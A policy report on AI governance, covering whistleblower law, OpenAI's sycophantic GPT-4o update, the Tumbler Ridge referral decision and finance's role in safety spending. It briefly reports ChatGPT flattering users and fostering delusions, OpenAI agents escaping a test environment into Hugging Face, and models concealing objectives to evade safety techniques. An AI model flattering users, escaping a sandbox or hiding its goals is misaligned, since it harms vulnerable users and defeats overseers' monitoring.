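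A spokesperson might tell a journalist that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, without having been shown the test that found it could. She spoke in good faith, but it is less clear that her statement was reasonable, since the company's own testers knew better and someone could have asked them. The ban gives the company a strong reason to check its public claims against test results, but it doesn't entitle the communications department to see them. The ban is also too narrow to cover the claim in the invented example that safeguards for people in distress work 98 per cent of the time, so a regulator would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

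### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives the anonymous channel and its strongest protections to a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

A covered employee can make a protected report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. If the company punishes her for it, she can sue, and she has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

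It is doubtful that this definition includes most people outside engineering. Consider three employees of a large frontier developer in California:

- *A support agent* receives a message from a user who says the chatbot gave him working instructions for a nerve agent. Her job is to answer users, so she is probably not a covered employee. She would have a better argument if the company had made support staff part of its incident response, because she could then claim to be responsible for "addressing" the risk.
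- *A finance analyst* notices that managers have cancelled the budget for a safeguard that the published framework promises. He manages budgets, not the risk of critical safety incidents, and would probably not qualify even though he has direct evidence that the company is about to break its own rules.
- *A marketing manager* receives a launch announcement that says tests found no serious weapons risk, and later sees a test report that contradicts it. She is responsible for the announcement but not for the risk it describes, so her claim to be a covered employee is weak too.

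The company could open its anonymous channel to all three, but it does not have to. SB 53 requires it to notify covered employees of their rights, but does not require it to notify these three.

Employees who are not "covered employees" under SB 53 may still have protection under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 explicitly preserves for them. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, whether to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

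The finance analyst and the marketing manager would each have a violation to report, because a large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. The support agent may have found the most urgent danger, but she may not have a violation to report, because a chatbot that gives someone dangerous instructions does not necessarily break the law. Like any member of the public, she can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but instructions that nobody has used may not yet count as one.

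The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. If the support agent told her manager about the nerve agent and nothing happened, she could report that. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by a fast-track procedure in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

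### New York, Illinois and the White House Accord

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law, while the White House has chosen a voluntary agreement with companies. They differ most in how they treat employees and auditors.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | September 2026 |
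| Reporting channel for staff | anonymous, for covered employees | none | confidential | none |
| Outside audit | not required | not required | every year | promised, with no fixed interval |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | none |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | none |

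New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that lawmakers dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts. Employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban on misleading statements as California's law. It also requires each large developer to name three people who can receive the regulator's questions about the Act, but not to tell those people anything in advance.

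Deadlines for reporting incidents may do more to spread information inside companies. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they learn enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. If a message sits in a support queue over a long weekend, the 72 hours could run out before a lawyer sees it.

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the internal reporting duties "enhanced". The main new requirement is a yearly audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the other two states have no equivalent.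 According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

Like the outside check that Anthropic already commissions, this audit tests only whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework never mentions customer support, the auditor has no reason to ask what support staff knew. Because a stricter framework makes for a stricter audit, a company that expects an audit may be tempted to promise less.

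The White House Accord on Super Intelligence focuses on oversight at the top of the company. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies promise to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An independent outside party assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside party.

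The committee has stronger duties than directors do under SB 53, because it must also make sure the company fixes the problems the committee hears about. But nobody can fine a company whose committee does nothing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit without meeting the same standard.

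### Possible changes in 2027

By early December 2026, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and politicians were debating whether one should override state laws. Keith (2026) reported on one such debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Its July version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which might have put the Illinois audits at risk.

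In November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people more strongly. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain under a divided government.

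*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggested after the midterm elections that states may act sooner. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. California has enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could make outside audits more credible, although SB 53 does not require them.

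### NIST and ISO standards

Voluntary management standards cover ordinary staff more than the state laws do. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that executives take responsibility for AI risk decisions and that staff receive training suited to their duties. It also encourages companies to involve people from different disciplines in these decisions, which is one of the clearer arguments in official guidance for consulting business departments.

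Outside bodies can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard requires senior management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities and regularly review whether the arrangements work. Everyone who does relevant work under the company's control must know about the policy and how their work contributes to it. The standard's controls include a process for reporting concerns, but a company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. An accountant at a certified company should therefore know that an AI policy exists, but may know nothing about the tests on an upcoming product.

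These standards can gain some legal force in California. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If the company commits in its framework to training staff in every department, the law also requires it to keep that commitment for as long as it remains in the framework.

### When someone has to act

The EU Code contains the clearest duty to act before a release. If a company that has signed the Code finds that a model's systemic risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. However, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The regulator can challenge the reasoning but usually has little time to do so before launch.

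The Code also requires a company to update that report if it has reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds. A material change in how people use the model can be such a reason. If a marketing campaign attracts a new group of users who use the model for a purpose the testers never considered, the company may have to reassess the risk. The company can recognize this only if the testers know about the campaign or the marketing team knows what the testers assumed.

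Under the state laws, a company's duty to act usually depends on what it has promised. If a developer's framework requires it to withhold a model until certain safeguards work, releasing the model early breaks the law, but the same release may be legal if the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk. A company that moves from firm rules to executive judgement, as Anthropic did in February 2026, therefore reduces what a state can enforce.

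If a company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, the company has some reason not to look very hard for incidents. New York's wording limits this problem, because facts that should have made the company suspicious are enough to start the reporting period. The EU Code goes further and requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. None of these rules requires a company to tell the support agent who forwarded a complaint what the investigators found, and neither does OpenAI's own framework.

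## User reports and growth targets at ChatGPT

In March 2025, people began writing to OpenAI's executives about extraordinary conversations they were having with ChatGPT. In April, the company released an update, then withdrew it within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. This fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users with agreement or praise when it should not. OpenAI had users' messages, testers' objections and figures on how often people came back, and it gave the most weight to the figures when it decided to launch.

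### OpenAI's account of the April update

OpenAI gave its own explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well. Each score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

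For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

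A small change in weights can have this effect. OpenAI has not published the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 25 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

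OpenAI then tested the new version offline, using fixed sets of questions instead of live users. These tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Its launch review had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

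OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given different versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good figures. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

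The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would stop a launch on testers' judgement alone, even if the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch review and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

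The company also admitted that it had communicated the update poorly. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and its release notes contained too little information. A customer support agent who does not know that the model changed on Friday has no reason to connect Saturday's complaints with the update.

OpenAI's account does not identify who made the launch decision, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone from support, legal or communications had a say. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials from US federal agencies, listed who made the decision among its open questions.

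### What employees told the New York Times

Employees later described the commercial side of the decision to reporters. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

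The emails in March came from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this was how the company learned of the behaviour. Users had therefore informed senior management of a possible problem about a month before the launch.

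But OpenAI's executives could not tell whether the few people they heard from were unusual or were among many thousands having such conversations. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and it did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

OpenAI knew much more about how often people used ChatGPT. In early 2023, it hired an audience measurement company to count the product's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. Nick Turley, a former Dropbox and Instacart employee who became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues could not see why this mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

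Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the answers from the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI's account mentions patterns of use but not daily return visits.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to HH. One member said the version felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but in that case staff had explicitly raised sycophancy and the launch review did not record it.

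OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's use of the measure, telling the reporters that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do return for that reason, but they may also return because they have become dependent on it.

OpenAI had some evidence of this from its own research. In the fall of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so the finding does not establish that heavy use harmed them. Still, anyone who knew of it would have had reason to ask why HH brought people back.

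Some of the sycophancy remained after OpenAI withdrew HH. The company restored GG, a version from late March whose improvements in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Altman had publicly described as too sycophantic.

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These are only the cases the reporters could find, so they cannot show how common such crises are, and they do not establish that ChatGPT caused each one. HH was the default model for only a few days, so it can account for few of them. The older model and the way people used it over weeks or months probably mattered more.

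OpenAI could have used a better test before it launched HH. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on one when HH came out.

### The replies Allan Brooks received

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years before he asked it about the number pi in May 2025. The discussion moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him he had created a new framework for understanding the world (NPR, 2026). Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, grew increasingly paranoid over about three weeks. He recovered with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2025).

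His conversations began after OpenAI withdrew HH. If he was using the default model, he was talking to the version the company had restored as the better one.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript, which was longer than all seven Harry Potter books, and published an analysis in October 2025. The analysis also covered Brooks's repeated messages to OpenAI support, which described the psychological harm in detail and included excerpts from the conversations. The replies were largely generic or beside the point, such as advice on personalization settings, according to Winsome Marketing's account of the analysis. Adler told TechCrunch in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that he was "really concerned" by how OpenAI had handled support.

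The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI handled the messages internally. Adler had left the company, so he could judge the replies Brooks received but could not tell whether an agent had also forwarded the complaint. Even if someone had forwarded it, Brooks got no sign of that while he was in trouble.

Support staff could have helped Brooks by sending his message to someone trained to answer it. They could also have helped the safety team by passing on his detailed account, with excerpts, of how an ordinary conversation became a delusion over several weeks. The executives had lacked such an account in March.

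It is less likely that support could have stopped the launch of HH. The A/B test covered few users, and most of them seemed pleased. People who enjoy flattery don't complain about it, and the senders of the March emails were enthusiastic too. A support system that sorts messages into praise and complaints would have filed many of those emails as praise.

Testers had a better opportunity before the test, when they could have turned the March emails into offline questions. They could have written conversations in which a user announces a great discovery, then checked how often each candidate version encouraged the user. A few dozen messages would have been enough to write these questions, though too few to measure how common the problem was.

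### From a support ticket to a safety team

To make use of user reports, a company needs not only goodwill from its support agents but also a process for labeling reports, setting thresholds, assigning an owner to each serious one, and replying.

Ticket labels should describe what the message contains, because a support agent cannot diagnose psychosis from an email. The agent can record that a user believes he has made a secret discovery, that he has stopped sleeping, or that a relative wrote on his behalf. The ticket should also show the date, the model version and, if known, the length of the conversation, so that staff can later check whether reports increased after an update.

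Some messages should go to a specialist at once, such as those that mention a death, a plan for suicide or a threat to someone else. Others matter mainly when they accumulate. Suppose a company receives 50,000 tickets a week, and about 20 describe a delusion that the chatbot encouraged. After an update, the number rises to 45. This is still less than 0.1 per cent of all tickets, so the average satisfaction score would hardly move. But if reports arrive independently, a count that averages 20 normally varies by about √20, or 4.5. An increase of 25 is more than five times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

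Wrong labels can hide the same increase. If software wrongly applies the label to one ordinary ticket in 100, it adds about 500 false reports a week. The increase would then raise the total from 520 to 545, and nobody would notice because the total normally varies by about 23. Someone in trust and safety therefore has to check the labelled tickets before the company counts them. A real increase can also have an innocent cause, such as a news story that prompts people to write about old conversations. Crossing the threshold should therefore start an inquiry, and the people who carry it out should decide what the increase means.

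A named person must investigate each report that passes the threshold and record why they closed it. That person needs access to the test results and enough authority to call for a launch review or ask for a rollback, and their bonus should not depend on return visits. Someone also has to cover weekends. HH reached all users on a Friday and OpenAI decided to withdraw it that Sunday, so a weekly summary would have come too late.

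A person should read the user's message and reply to it. In Brooks's case, a useful reply would have told him that ChatGPT can confidently make false claims, suggested that he stop the conversation and speak to someone he trusted, and given him a local source of help. An agent who knew of the fault could also have told him, in one sentence, that ChatGPT had not reported the conversation inside OpenAI, despite giving him the impression that it had.

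The agent also needs an answer, or she will probably put less effort into labelling. A message such as "We have reproduced this in long conversations; use the new reply" is enough.

Transcripts can contain a person's most private thoughts, so the safety team should get them without names where possible, and most managers need only the number of reports. Built In, a trade publication, recommends that companies protect conversations about mental health in particular. A small company can handle reports with a shared list of labels and one person on call, but this is harder for a company with hundreds of millions of users, which may depend on software to answer most messages.

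### The Tumbler Ridge account

A report can also reach specialists, lawyers and senior managers without leading to the action some of them recommend. In June 2025, OpenAI discussed whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user in Canada and decided against it.

In February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then herself, according to the authorities. About two dozen others were injured. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports these facts and the legal claims that followed.

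In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system to detect people who return after a ban, but the company found the second account only after her name became public.

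The Wall Street Journal reported on the internal debate, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays its account. Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided not to.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarizes later Journal reporting on a meeting that summer about the criteria for such referrals. Staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and the investigators wanted to refer many more. The legal team argued for more user privacy, a view Altman had reportedly expressed too.

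The lawyers had a serious argument, since most people who write about violence never commit any, and an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family. The Journal also reported that OpenAI decided not to refer to the police a teenager in Texas who acted out detailed school shootings with ChatGPT, and employees knew of no violence by him since. The reviewers in June 2025 could not know which users who wrote about violence would attack someone.

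However, the threshold required a danger that was both credible and imminent. Someone can describe violence for days without naming a victim or a date, so reviewers may find the danger credible without being able to say that it is imminent. The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer see whether the user's messages were becoming more specific, unless it found the user's new account.

The parties dispute who decided not to alert the police. Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 claim that OpenAI's investigators recommended an alert and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and public policy under Chris Lehane, overruled them. The complaints also claim that Altman ratified the decision. They make the claims about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs do not assert direct knowledge. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was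 involved and denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

British Columbia makes a similar claim without relying on Lehane's role. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but leadership declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". No court has yet decided between these accounts.

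According to Kwon, investigators and lawyers worked out the standards under the chief strategy officer. The plaintiffs say a communications department blocked a safety referral. In both accounts, people outside engineering were closely involved, but their involvement did not lead to a warning to the police. Employees who wanted to alert the police needed a way to reach someone who could overrule the decision not to, and who was not responsible for the company's legal exposure or reputation.

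OpenAI's government relations staff may also have lacked information about the flagged conversations. *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' coverage, reports that the company met provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not disclose the conversations. If this is accurate, the people at the meeting may have known and kept quiet, or nobody may have told them.

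### What OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under these criteria. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve its detection of banned users who return. Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

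Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria and got no answer. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would review cases it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. The review would matter because the old threshold could have excluded other dangerous users.

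Referrals to law enforcement seem to have risen sharply. OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that it had made over 200 in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that rate, it would make more than 800 a year, over 26 times the highest figure the Journal gave for the earlier period, though the two figures may not count the same things. OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome, so it is unclear how many referrals, if any, prevented violence or sent police to the homes of harmless people. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on such cases in early 2027.

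In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI also has reason to strengthen the chatbot's own safeguards, because a journalist for Mother Jones (2026) got past them in April while pretending to plan an attack.

### Whether ChatGPT became safer for people in distress

The evidence is better for ChatGPT's treatment of vulnerable users, because outsiders have tested it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes for sycophancy. The next month OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. The MIT team that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated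 crises.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later tested several chatbots using an invented user with symptoms of psychosis. A newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude tried to calm the conversation, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

These results are encouraging, but the Stanford psychiatrists also found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. Brooks got into trouble in this kind of conversation. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

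OpenAI also began searching conversations for signs of distress. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any large population have these conditions, so the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. The company was not looking for these signs in the spring of 2025, so it probably cannot tell whether the share has fallen since then.

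There is less evidence that customer support improved. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives support tickets a role mainly in dealing with harms much larger than one user's delusion. Testing the model also cannot show whether someone who wrote to OpenAI as Brooks did would now get a better reply.

OpenAI also remained interested in return visits. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the message, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. A team with ten weeks to reach such a goal has a strong reason to prefer whichever version brings people back each day, as HH did, although making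 the product more useful can also raise the number.

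## Finance: budgets, launch delays and investors

A goal like the one OpenAI set in October 2025, to increase daily users by 5 per cent, soon becomes part of a revenue forecast. The finance staff who prepare that forecast also affect risk through the budget for safety work, their estimates of what a launch delay would cost, and what they help tell investors.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

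Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, sometimes very large ones. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that July, spread over the four years.

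This was less than a fifth of the company's future computing power. If a company has 100 units when it makes such a promise and 1,000 units two years later, it has promised the team only 20 units, or 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so it could have kept the promise by providing a quarter of the amount each year, or almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth.

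Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests and that its allocation never came close to 20 per cent. Leike's public statement fits their account.

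A finance manager could have made the promise easier to check by setting a quarterly amount and recording what the team requested, received and used. A director could then have seen a shortfall after three months. A fixed amount can be wasteful because a new team may not be ready to use its full share, but the company could lend the unused part to other teams as long as it recorded the loan.

### Engineers moved to security in 2026

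Companies can also assign more people to safety work. In 2026, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That was nearly 3 per cent of its staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure, according to a Reuters article that NDTV republished. Reuters got the figure from one person. Production engineers usually keep live systems running, while product engineers build features, so this transfer is hard to compare with one of product engineers.

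Security work of this kind mainly protects a company's code, models and data. It can also stop a model from getting out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face that summer. It would do little to stop a chatbot from failing people in distress.

Five people told Reuters that employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. If the five people are right, the board and senior managers had known of the concerns for years before the August transfer.

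Such a transfer leaves the engineers' salaries unchanged, so it is easy to overlook the features the company doesn't build as a result. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue as over $6.6 million per employee over 12 months. Multiplying that by 150 people gives about $1 billion a year, but this exaggerates the cost of moving them, because existing products keep selling while they do other work. OpenAI described its next effort as a "security sprint", which suggests a short project, but the new safeguards will need maintenance afterwards, and finance has to budget for that separately.

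### What a delay costs and what it saves

Suppose a company is considering a delay that would cost it $40 million in profit. If the product fails badly after launch, the company will lose $1 billion in compensation, repairs and lost customers. On average, the delay saves money if:

(chance of failure without the delay − chance with the delay) × loss from a failure > cost of the delay

A delay that costs $40 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a failure that would cost the company $1 billion by more than 4 percentage points. If the failure would also do $4 billion of harm to people outside the company, the total loss is $5 billion and the break-even falls to 0.8 percentage points.

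Whether a delay breaks even depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the chance of failure is 3 per cent to begin with, even a delay that eliminated it would save the company an average of only $30 million. That is less than the delay would cost, counting only the company's own finances.

If the delay lowers the chance of harm from 3 to 2 per cent, it saves the company $10 million and outsiders $40 million on average. Because the delay costs the company $40 million, the company is $30 million worse off, although the company and outsiders together are $10 million better off. A finance manager who counts only the company's losses will recommend against the delay, even with correct arithmetic.

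Courts can narrow this gap by making the company compensate outsiders. If it expects to pay for a quarter of their harm, its own loss rises to $2 billion and its break-even falls to 2 points. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. So in the worst failures, the victims would probably bear most of the loss.

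The $40 million is uncertain too. If customers wait for the product, much of the profit arrives later, but if they sign long contracts with a competitor, the company may lose that profit for years. It also has to keep paying for the computing power it has reserved. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade and cannot cancel most of these agreements, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A company with such fixed costs saves little during a delay, so its profit falls by almost as much as its sales.

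In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, suggests asking the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay as a stress test before the board approves a launch. The model should show which computing bills continue, what the company owes customers, and what happens to cash, forecasts and pay. The exercise can reveal that a company could not afford to use a rule that allows it to pause.

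The calculation leaves out several other things. Users go without the new version during a delay, and if the old one is worse, some of them are harmed. A delay may reduce the damage from a failure without making the failure less likely. A limited release might remove most of the risk for a fraction of the $40 million. Other AI companies could also lose money. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and strict regulation. If part of the $4 billion represents deaths, someone also had to assign a dollar value to a life.

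### Why the probability is hard to estimate

The calculation depends on the chance of a large loss, which safety tests do not measure. In the invented chatbot example, testers knew that the safeguard failed in 15 of 100 long conversations. They did not know how likely those failures were to lead to deaths, lawsuits and a billion-dollar loss, or how much six more weeks of work would reduce that chance.

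Developers also cannot tell from past launches whether delays prevent serious failures. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop in the chance of a serious failure from 3 to 2 per cent would require about 3,800 launches with a delay and 3,800 without one. No developer has launched nearly that many frontier models, and each new model differs from those before it.

The tests may also become less reliable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that the company says this may make their alignment harder to measure. Anthropic also told investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it.

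Two researchers who left Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 per cent. Sam Altman said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but argued that a risk of 10, 8 or 6 per cent would be equally intolerable, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026).

That reasoning works for extinction, but small differences matter in the $40 million example. Considering only its own interests, the company should launch if the delay would lower the chance of failure by 3 percentage points, and wait if the reduction would be 5 points.

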